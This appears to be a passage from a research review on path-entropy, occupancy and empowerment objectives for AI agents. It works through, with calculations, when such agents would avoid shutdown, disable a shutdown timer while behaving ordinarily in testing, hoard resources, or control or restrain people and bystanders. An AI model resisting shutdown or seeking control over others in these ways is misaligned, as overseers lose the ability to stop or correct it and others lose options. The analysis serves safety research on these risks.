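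The measures ranked the 50 states similarly but not identically. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.75 between empowerment and goal revelation and 0.62 between goal revelation and B. Empowerment and goal revelation had the same top state in 58 percent of environments, and goal revelation and B did in 42 percent. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would have the same top state only 2 percent of the time, so the paper understates the agreement when it compares the 42 percent to a coin flip. But these environments had no useless switches or crossed wires, and the measures could disagree much more in environments with either.

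### Where path entropy fits

The paper does not discuss path entropy, but the definitions imply another inequality. For any policy, the directed information equals the entropy of the path of states minus the part that comes from chance. This version of empowerment therefore can't exceed the highest path entropy any policy could achieve. Under the paper's assumptions, an agent with high individual power must have at least some variety in its available paths. Paths can also vary entirely by chance, so variety alone doesn't guarantee any empowerment or individual power.

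Both of the paper's examples also count against path entropy as a measure of power. The first contains no randomness, so the switch board's path entropy equals its empowerment, 9 bits. In the second, crossing the wires doesn't change how varied the paths are.

The path entropy in Wissner-Gross and Freer's theory is even less connected to power, because it describes undirected motion instead of the best policy. Suppose random motion would press a certain lever once in 1,000 tries. The lever adds only about 0.01 bits to the path entropy, but it gives 1 bit of empowerment to an agent that can press it at will. Path entropy is lower than empowerment here, so the inequality doesn't hold for this version of path entropy. Under the uniform noise in Kappen's argument, path entropy would not depend on the agent's abilities at all.

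An agent with a real task has no reason to value the 1,024 nearly identical ways of counting sheep in Thorstad's Dreamland, but moving freely among them is worth 10 bits per step to an agent that maximizes the variety of its states. If the second agent has only nine moves at each step outside Dreamland, or 3.17 bits, it would enter Dreamland and give up its power over everything else.

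## Would a path-entropy maximizer avoid shutdown?

A path-entropy maximizer that would give up everything for Dreamland should also try hard to avoid shutdown. Permanent shutdown is an absorbing state with a single action, "stay off", so every later step adds zero entropy. With discrete actions and states, entropy is never negative, so no state can be worth less than "off", and any state that leaves the agent a real choice is worth more. The same reasoning applies to a robot's empty battery, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues give as an example of a terminal state.

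Agents with other goals usually have a weaker reason to avoid shutdown. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) credits Steve Omohundro with the argument that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for most objectives. But a robot that sorts a pile of letters has no reason to stay on once it has finished, and a robot meant to save electricity may do best by switching itself off. A path-entropy maximizer never finishes its task, and staying on is part of its objective.

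*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that heads for shutdown because shutdown has a reward of zero and every other state has a negative reward. Path entropy cannot have this effect when actions are discrete, because it is then never negative. It can be negative when actions are continuous, which is why the four-legged robot would have had an incentive to fall if its commands had covered a narrower range.

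### An off button among five actions

Suppose that at every step an agent can make one of four ordinary moves or press a button that switches it off for good. If it follows the occupancy principle and only action entropy counts, the soft Bellman equation gives, in bits,

V = log₂(4 × 2^(γV) + 1)

The 1 comes from the button, because "off" has a value of zero and 2⁰ = 1. The agent presses the button with probability 1/(4 × 2^(γV) + 1), which equals 2^(−V).

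If the discount factor is 0.5 and y = 2^(V/2), then y² = 4y + 1. The positive solution is y = 2 + √5, or about 4.24, so 2^V = y² is about 17.9. The agent therefore presses the button about 1/17.9, or 5.6 percent, of the time.

| | Chance of pressing "off" at each step | Average number of steps until it does |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 20% | 5 |
| Occupancy agent, discount factor 0.5 | 5.6% | 18 |
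| Occupancy agent, discount factor 0.7 | 1% | 105 |
| Occupancy agent, discount factor 0.9 | About 1 in a million | About a million |

For a far-sighted agent with n ordinary moves and discount factor γ, the chance of choosing shutdown is close to 1 in n^(1/(1−γ)). Many of the occupancy experiments use a discount factor of 0.99. With that value and four moves, the chance is about 1 in 10⁶⁰.

The equation makes an occupancy agent's transitions to terminal states rare, and how rare depends on the discount factor and the number of moves. It doesn't exclude them, although Moreno-Bote and colleagues write that the agent fills the space of possible paths while "explicitly excluding transitions to terminal states".

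This also complicates the definition of shutdown resistance. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* acknowledges that its definition lets an agent resist as long as it shuts down later. Any such definition needs a deadline, because even the agent with a discount factor of 0.9 eventually presses the button.

### Disabling a timer

An agent that won't switch itself off might still let someone else do it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) presents Elliott Thornley's version of the problem as the task of designing agents that shut down when someone presses a button and don't try to prevent or cause the button press.

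Suppose that a timer will shut the agent down after five steps. The agent can disable the timer, but this takes three steps in a row during which it has only one available action. At all other times it has four moves, worth 2 bits per step. Leaving aside the small amount of entropy in the decision itself, its possible plans are worth:

| Plan | Discount factor 0.9 | Discount factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
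| Let the shutdown happen | 8.2 bits | 3.9 bits |
| Disable the timer at once | 14.6 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Move freely for two steps, then disable the timer | 15.6 bits | 3.1 bits |

At a discount factor of 0.9, disabling the timer at once is worth 10.1 nats and letting the shutdown happen is worth 5.7, so the agent disables the timer. At 0.5, the values are 0.35 and 2.7, so it lets the shutdown happen. Disabling the timer means giving up three steps of freedom to gain an endless future, and at 0.5 the agent discounts that future too heavily for it to make up for the lost steps.

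Disabling the timer at once beats accepting shutdown when the discount factor is above about 0.84. If the agent waits until the last possible moment to disable it, the threshold falls to 0.79. Neither threshold depends on how many moves the agent has, because extra moves raise the value of every plan in the same proportion. The best plan is also hard to detect in testing, because the agent behaves ordinarily for two steps before it does anything to the timer.

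An occupancy agent mixes its plans instead of always following the best one. If disabling the timer is a fifth option at each of the first three steps, a random agent disables it 49 percent of the time. An occupancy agent does so 26 percent of the time with a discount factor of 0.5 and 99.9 percent with a discount factor of 0.9.

### Why the agent has no reason to defer

*The Off-Switch Game* describes a robot that has a reason to let a person switch it off. The robot knows that its estimate of what is useful may be wrong, so the person's decision is evidence that it was about to do something harmful. A path-entropy maximizer has no such uncertainty about what is useful. It may be wrong about where its actions lead, so a warning about a hidden pit would help it. But if a person switches it off because it is annoying the neighbors, that gives it no information about how to increase its path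 entropy.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* requires only that agents accept shutdown requests in specified circumstances. It also drops the ban on causing such requests, since it might be good for an agent to encourage its own shutdown if its actions would lead to catastrophe. A path-entropy maximizer would have no reason to encourage its own shutdown unless the catastrophe also reduced its options.

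*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) models "off" in the usual way, as a state with zero reward forever. It proves that an agent that simply maximizes the discounted sum of a single reward function cannot meet all five of the paper's criteria for accepting correction across a broad class of environments. The proof concerns fixed rewards, so it doesn't directly cover the occupancy bonus, which depends on the agent's own policy. The paper's remedy is to rank several objectives, with the safety objectives first. Someone could build an occupancy agent the same way, ranking obedience to shutdown above variety, but the obedience would come entirely from the added rule.

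An agent also can't avoid a shutdown that isn't in its model of the world. *The Off-Switch Game* describes related work that treats the off switch as an interruption, so that under certain conditions an agent can learn the same policy it would have learned without interruptions. This might work for an occupancy agent too, as long as it never learned what the switch did.

### Horizons and random drift

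With a fixed horizon and no discounting, the agent with the timer gains by disabling it only if its horizon is longer than eight steps, because a shutdown beyond the horizon doesn't affect its choices. This applies to causal entropic forces and empowerment, which both use fixed horizons. Under the occupancy principle, a more distant shutdown has less weight, but the weight never reaches zero.

The causal entropic force is also limited because it is based on what would happen if the system drifted at random. Suppose that disabling the timer takes three correct choices in a row, each from five options. Random motion would disable the timer before it ran out only about 2 percent of the time, so the possibility would add little to the path entropy. The force might still lead an object to disable the timer if each step raised the path entropy, but this would not involve planning the sequence.

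Kappen's objection that uniform noise makes the force zero does not apply if shutdown ends a system's random motion. In that case, only the steps before shutdown add entropy. Path entropy is roughly the entropy per step multiplied by the expected number of steps before shutdown, so the force pushes the system toward states from which random motion would take longer to reach "off".

But in Wissner-Gross and Freer's model the random kicks come from a heat reservoir, so air molecules would keep bumping into a robot after its power was cut. If the noise is the same whether the robot is on or off, the path entropy is also the same, and the force is zero again. The shutdown argument therefore works for the 2013 equations only if "off" means the end of all motion.

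The answer is clearer for empowerment. A shut-down agent has zero empowerment because its actions do nothing, so an agent that always moves to the state with the highest empowerment would never press its off button while it had a better option. It might still prefer states where the button is within reach. If four moves lead to four different places, a working off button adds a fifth possible outcome and raises one-step empowerment from 2 bits to 2.32.

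With the timer, a short horizon makes an empowerment agent passive. Once it has started to disable the timer, it has no choice of action for the next two steps, so its two-step empowerment is zero. It therefore keeps moving freely instead. If it looks five steps ahead, and every sequence of free moves leads to a different state, its empowerment is 6 bits after starting and about 5 bits after waiting one step, so it starts immediately.

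### Shutdown as a pause

Real machines can be switched back on. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* notes that a modeler can treat an intervention as the end of one run, after which people choose what to do next and can start a new run. The published occupancy experiments make death permanent, but their equation also covers an agent that expects to be restarted.

Suppose the off button now stops the agent for ten steps and then lets it carry on as before. With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent presses the button about once in 13,500 steps instead of once in a million. With a factor of 0.99, it presses the button only about once in 2 million steps. The more patient agent avoids the pause more strongly because it gives nearly full weight to all ten lost steps, each worth 2 bits.

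The agent would, however, give up much less to prevent a pause than to prevent a permanent shutdown. If the timer only triggers a pause, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 gains by disabling it only when the pause lasts at least five steps. With a shorter pause, the agent loses less, after discounting, than it would by spending three steps disabling the timer. Whether a restartable agent resists depends on how long it expects to be off, how hard resistance is, and whether it expects someone to restart it with its options intact.

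Under causal entropic forces, a pause would likewise count as a loss of the steps it covered, if the noise really stopped. An empowerment agent with a five-step horizon would rate a five-step pause the same as a permanent shutdown, because in both cases its actions would not affect what it sensed at the end.

### Subtracting the number of actions

Rewarding relative entropy instead, which is entropy minus the maximum possible in each state, removes the aversion to shutdown. The best score is then zero in every state, including "off", so the agent with the off button presses it 20 percent of the time, as a random agent would.

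This indifference doesn't make the agent obedient. It disables the timer 49 percent of the time, because the three steps this takes also score zero and it has no reason to avoid them. It also has no reason to do anything useful. A positive reward for each step of work would give it one, but would also bring back the ordinary motive for staying on.

A designer could get the same effect by penalizing an occupancy agent for each step it stays on. If the agent always has four moves available, a penalty of 2 bits per step makes staying on and shutting down equally valuable. With a smaller penalty, the agent still prefers to stay on. With a larger one, it tries to get itself shut down, which Thornley's version of the problem forbids. The right penalty also changes with the number of available moves.

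The same trick would make a causal entropic force zero everywhere if the reference were the system's own undirected motion, because the relative entropy between a distribution and itself is always zero. Empowerment is unaffected because it already compares the outcomes of each action with the average outcome. It is still zero when the agent is off.

### Counting the rest of the world

Kiefer's objection that death should attract an occupancy agent doesn't extend to shutdown merely because a machine's surroundings still have high entropy after it is off. Suppose the surroundings add 10 bits per step whether the agent is on or off. With a discount factor of 0.9, being off is then worth 100 bits instead of zero, and staying on is worth 120 instead of 20. The difference is still 20 bits, so the agent is no more willing to press the button than before.

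Shutdown is attractive only if it adds more variety to everything else than the agent itself contributes. Kiefer's argument is therefore stronger for an animal, which decays after death, than for a computer, which mostly cools down when switched off. A running computer also produces heat, so switching it off would often reduce physical entropy.

The variety of other agents' behavior could matter more. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues simulated an agent sharing a small arena with a pet that moved at random. The agent could open or close a fence that confined the pet but not the agent. When state entropy had no weight, the agent left the fence open about half the time. When state entropy counted as much as action entropy, it left the fence open nearly all the time, though its own actions became somewhat less varied.

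Nothing in that experiment could die or shut down, but by the same logic, an agent with 2 bits of choice per step might accept shutdown if it were blocking people's way and its absence gave them more than 2 extra bits per step. An empowerment maximizer would not accept shutdown for this reason unless the designer added other people's empowerment to the objective, because an agent's own empowerment counts only what the agent controls.

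### How agents behave near an absorbing state

In the published simulations, hunger is the closest thing to a shutdown timer. The energy reserve counts down to an absorbing state, and the agent can reset it only by going to food, which means giving up some freedom. The occupancy agent of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, which roamed until its energy ran low, behaved much like an agent following the best plan for the timer. The objective gives the agent no reason to treat a person's decision to switch it off differently from starvation.

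The simulated agents also took risks. The equation explains how an agent can accept small risks of death and still almost never choose certain shutdown. Suppose an agent with four moves and a discount factor of 0.9 has a future worth 20 bits. A move with a 1 percent chance of death lowers the expected value of that future by 0.18 bits, after discounting by one step, so the agent makes it 88 percent as often as a safe move. With a discount factor of 0.99, the future is worth 200 bits, and the agent makes the risky move only 25 percent as often as a safe one.

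The risks also depend on how much weight the agent gives to state entropy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added random disturbances to one half of the ground under their four-legged robot. When the disturbances were strong enough to make a fall more likely, robots that gave state entropy little or no weight avoided that half. As the weight increased, robots were drawn more to the disturbed half, although nearly all still survived most of a 1,000-step episode. In the cart-and-pole experiment described earlier, the same attraction to noise did shorten survival.

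In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's version of active inference, an agent usually receives a penalty rather than a reward for each step it is alive. The agents that preferred starvation when death carried no penalty therefore stood to gain from dying, like the agent with negative rewards. A designer can adjust the penalty for death directly, whereas an occupancy agent's aversion to death follows from its discount factor and its available actions.

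### Evidence from shutdown tests

There appears to be no published experiment in which an agent maximizing path entropy, empowerment or occupancy could resist a shutdown ordered by someone else. The starvation experiments come close, but their agents never had to choose between obeying a person and keeping their options open.

Researchers run shutdown tests on language models. *ShutdownMod* (2026), one recent evaluation, cites *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, a 2026 paper by Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish. Developers train these models to predict text, complete tasks and follow instructions, not to maximize the variety of their futures. Resistance that arises from unfinished tasks fits Omohundro's argument that survival is a means to other goals, but it is not evidence about agents whose objective includes staying on.

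Researchers could easily test this directly by adding the five-step timer to one of the existing grid worlds, keeping food plentiful, and varying only the discount factor. If the agent always had four ordinary moves, it should disable the timer in about a quarter of runs at a discount factor of 0.5 and in nearly all of them at 0.9. Telling the agent that someone would restart it after two steps should remove most of its incentive to disable the timer.

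## Would it take control of resources and other agents?

In his 2013 interview with io9, Wissner-Gross said that intelligence may emerge from "trying to take control of the world", specifically of all possible futures. He predicted that AI systems would resist confinement, and suggested that general AI could even be defined as the result of a process that tries to avoid confinement. He thought such systems need not fight each other, because cooperation should emerge whenever it opens more futures than competition does. When asked how friendly such a superintelligence would be, he said there was no universal answer yet.

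The equations support part of this. If the force that Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed exists, it points away from boundaries that cut off paths. It would push a confined system toward an exit if there were more variety outside and random motion could get there within the horizon. But an agent with 100 moves per step inside and 10 outside has no reason to leave, and it would stay in Thorstad's Dreamland indefinitely. Avoiding confinement is also a poor definition of intelligence, because unintelligent things do it too, such as gas leaking out of a cylinder.

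"Control" is also too strong a word for what the equations describe, since a cork in a turbulent stream has many possible futures but no control over which one happens.

Wissner-Gross also told io9 about an earlier version of the balancing experiment, with an agent on a pogo stick. The software found a way of pushing up and down that could "break" the simulation, and he compared this to an AI trying to escape from a box. The anecdote is plausible, because programs that search for high scores often exploit bugs, and a broken simulation may have allowed more varied motion. But the software could do this without representing its confinement, and the experiment is not one of the four in the 2013 paper. He also suggested that a self-improving AI might come to maximize its future possibilities. This is more speculative, since the paper doesn't describe a system that rewrites its own objective.

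### When does an agent have enough?

A path-entropy maximizer values a resource only for the paths it opens. Energy makes paths longer, because an agent that runs out has to stop. Tools and machines increase the number of possible paths by giving the agent more choices at each step.

Suppose an agent looks ten steps ahead, has four moves at each step and uses 1 unit of energy per step. Ten units of energy last for all ten steps and allow 20 bits of path entropy, so an eleventh unit adds nothing. Extra space can also stop adding value. Moving a wall from 11 squares away to 100 opens no new ten-step paths.

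Now suppose that energy is plentiful, and that the agent collects either tools or robots instead. It uses one tool at each step, or gives each robot its own choice of four moves. The path entropy over ten steps, in bits, is:

| What the agent collects | 10 units | 20 units | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Different tools | 33 | 43 | 100 |
| Robots | 200 | 400 | 20,000 |

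Each doubling of the number of tools adds 10 bits, so each additional tool adds less than the one before, though always something. Each robot adds 20 bits, no matter how many the agent already has. The agent therefore has a reason to keep building robots as long as building each one reduces its freedom elsewhere by less than 20 bits. If all the robots had to carry out the same command, only the first would add anything.

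Discounting makes the limit on energy gradual. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with 50 units has a future worth 19.9 bits, and unlimited energy would raise this only to 20. In any finite model, the value of a state has a ceiling, which follows from a convergence proof by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues. With both entropy weights at 1, the ceiling is

V ≤ (log n + H) / (1 − γ)

where n is the largest number of actions available in any state and H is the highest state entropy of any action. Robots keep their value in the table only because each new one lengthens the list of actions.

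The published occupancy experiments don't show whether an agent would hoard. In the four-room world, food adds nothing once the agent's reserve is full, and the agent can't build tools or keep food from anyone else.

An agent that takes only enough of a resource to last through its planning horizon can still harm others if the resource is scarce. Suppose two agents share a store of 15 units of energy, and each uses one unit per step. If the first to arrive has a ten-step horizon, it takes 10 units and leaves the other enough for only five steps. If it has a 15-step horizon, it takes all 15 units and leaves the other with none.

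### Obstacles, noise and variety

Other agents can obstruct a path-entropy maximizer, make the results of its actions less predictable, or add variety of their own. How the maximizer treats them depends on whose variety it counts.

Suppose a person makes one of four moves at each step, and the agent can't predict which. The agent could leave the person alone, confine the person to one spot, or get the person to obey any of four commands. If the person doesn't affect the agent's own movements, and the agent can see where the person goes, the person adds this many bits per step:

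| What the agent maximizes | Confined person | Free person | Obedient person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy only | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Action and state entropy equally | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 0 | 2 |

With equal weights, the agent gains nothing by commanding someone who is already completely unpredictable. But people have plans, which make them partly predictable. If a person makes one move 70 percent of the time and each of the other three 10 percent of the time, leaving them free is worth 1.36 bits. The agent could gain another 0.64 bits by taking command and giving random orders, or by confusing the person enough to have the same effect. If state entropy has no weight, or if the agent maximizes empowerment, a free person is worth nothing to it, so it gains the full 2 bits by making the person obey.

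The closest thing to taking control of resources or other agents in the occupancy experiments is the mouse that lured the cat away from the food. State entropy had no weight in that experiment.

### The pet and the fence

The pet experiment described earlier let an agent control another animal's space. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues used a five-by-five arena with a fence along the middle column that blocks only the pet, and a lever in one corner that opens and closes it. At each step, the pet stays put or moves to a neighboring square, with each option equally likely. The researchers ran 70 episodes of 2,000 steps for each of 11 values of the state weight β.

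The fence was open only about half the time with β at 0, because the agent gained nothing from where the pet went and pressing the lever was just a way to vary its own actions. With β at 1, the fence was open nearly all the time. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, because the agent gives up some of its own variety to increase the pet's.

The agent gives up little by leaving the lever alone. On the lever's square, it can stay put, move to any of three other squares or press the lever, and these five options allow 2.32 bits of action entropy. Not pressing the lever reduces this to 2 bits, but only on that square. In return, the pet's movements produce an average of about 2.8 bits per step instead of 2.4.

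Random movement is also different from freedom. A pet that could go anywhere but always walked to its bowl would add no state entropy once the agent knew its habits. A machine that threw the pet onto random squares would add plenty, so the agent would prefer the machine. The agent would also open the fence for a pet that felt safer behind it. A measure of the pet's freedom would have to capture what the pet could bring about, as empowerment does, or which goals it could reach, as individual power does.

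### When one agent's control reduces another's

An agent that maximizes its own empowerment can have a reason to restrain others. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, where agents treat one another's possible actions as noise, an agent's empowerment over a single channel is

E = ½ log₂[1 + S/(N + I)]

where S is the strength of the agent's own effect, N is the observation noise and I is the interference from others. With S at 3 and N at 1, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment when it is alone. Interference of 2 cuts this to half a bit. Because I depends on what the others could do, a neighbor that merely keeps still doesn't help. The agent benefits only if the neighbor loses influence over it.

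The paper tests this on two pendulums whose tips are joined by an elastic tendon. Each has a motor at its hinge and acts to increase its control over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and stay there, restraining the weaker one through the tendon. When the motors were similar, both pendulums could reach the top together, though each generally had less empowerment than a dominant pendulum. A pendulum with a motor too weak to get upright alone could do so when the other pendulum acted to increase the weaker one's empowerment.

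The stronger pendulum dominated as a side effect of controlling itself. Nobody programmed it to dominate or rewarded it for influencing the other pendulum. The paper contrasts its agents with those of Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who in 2019 explicitly rewarded agents for changing what other agents did.

Salge and colleagues describe a similar range of outcomes in Capdepuy's earlier research. In some settings, one agent could gain empowerment only at another's expense. In others, selfish agents all ended up with high empowerment, or settled into something like game-theoretic equilibria. Wissner-Gross was therefore right that cooperation depends on the details of the system. His cooperation puzzle probably involved no conflict of interest, so it is weak evidence about how often cooperation would emerge.

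### Assistants and bystanders

Some researchers have built assistants that maximize a person's empowerment instead of the assistant's own. The assistant in *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) is designed to help people without guessing their goals, by clearing a path so that they can reach a goal themselves. Du and colleagues believed they were the first to use empowerment successfully to assist real people. However, an assistant that knew the person's goal could do better.

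*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to larger problems. Its assistant learns to predict future states both with and without knowing the person's latest action. The more knowing the action improves the prediction, the more influence the person has, and the higher the assistant's reward. This measure, called *effective empowerment*, captures the influence of the actions a person actually takes rather than the maximum they could have.

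They tested it in Overcooked, a cooking game, with a simulated partner that imitated human play. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 points, compared with 69 when the assistant acted at random and 5 when it used the older AvE method. In another kitchen, the assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, even though another pot was nearly full.

Myers and colleagues also prove that, over a long enough horizon, high effective empowerment guarantees a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which rules out cases like the useless switchboard described earlier. Real goals are less evenly spread, and some of them use up options. The researchers give the example of a couple who have a child and can then travel to fewer places on vacation, which an assistant shouldn't prevent. They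 also warn that reversing the sign of the objective would produce a tool for disempowering people, such as political opponents.

An assistant can also disempower people unintentionally. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated a user, an assistant and a bystander on a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each headed for their own goals, and a new goal appeared whenever they reached one. The researchers trained assistants either to maximize the user's effective empowerment three steps ahead or to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of 100 random layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted at random.

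| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In some layouts, the assistant blocked the bystander by standing on its goal or in a narrow gap. When assistants that inferred goals were able to freeze the bystander, they did so whenever it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The empowerment assistants had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they already assumed it would move at random when they estimated the user's empowerment.

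The 96 percent is strong evidence of harm, but the figures for empowerment are harder to interpret. The definition counts any decrease, however small. If training raised or lowered the bystander's empowerment at random, about half of the layouts would show a decrease, and three of the four empowerment figures are below half. Disempowerment is also measured relative to a random assistant. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start, and the trained assistant left it there. This counts as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box by accident, even though the bystander would have been just as trapped with no assistant.

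Yang and colleagues also tried giving the bystander's empowerment equal weight in the objective. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached significantly fewer goals.

These assistants maximize someone else's empowerment, so the results are not direct evidence about an agent that maximizes its own path entropy. They do show that counting only one party's options leaves everyone else unprotected. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* does not claim that empowerment, goal revelation or individual power would be a safe objective by itself.

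### How far does "power-seeking" fit?

The term covers several kinds of behavior, and the case for each is different:

| Behavior | When a path-entropy maximizer would do it | Evidence from simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Leave a confined space | When there is enough variety outside to repay the effort of getting out | A particle left a small room for a larger one |
| Collect energy | Until more would hardly lengthen its future | Occupancy agents did, with a capped reserve |
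| Accumulate without limit | When each new unit adds actions or outcomes | None |
| Manipulate or restrain others | When they reduce its options | The mouse lured the cat away; a strong pendulum restrained a weak one, but to increase its empowerment |
| Take command of people | When its own choices count for more than theirs, or when they are predictable | None |

In most worlds where walls confine the agent and it needs energy, the objective would lead it to get out and collect some energy. Concluding that it would also accumulate resources without limit or take command of people requires further assumptions about which actions are available and how it weights its own choices. Even then, the agent would be seeking variety, which is not always power in Turner and colleagues' sense of being able to achieve many goals. For example, it would value having a thousand robots wander about at its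 command, even if they never accomplished anything.

The agent also has to be able to plan. If building a robot takes ten correct choices in a row, with four options each time, random motion would build it only about once in a million attempts, so the causal entropic force would give the robot almost no weight. An occupancy agent could value the robot fully and build it on purpose.
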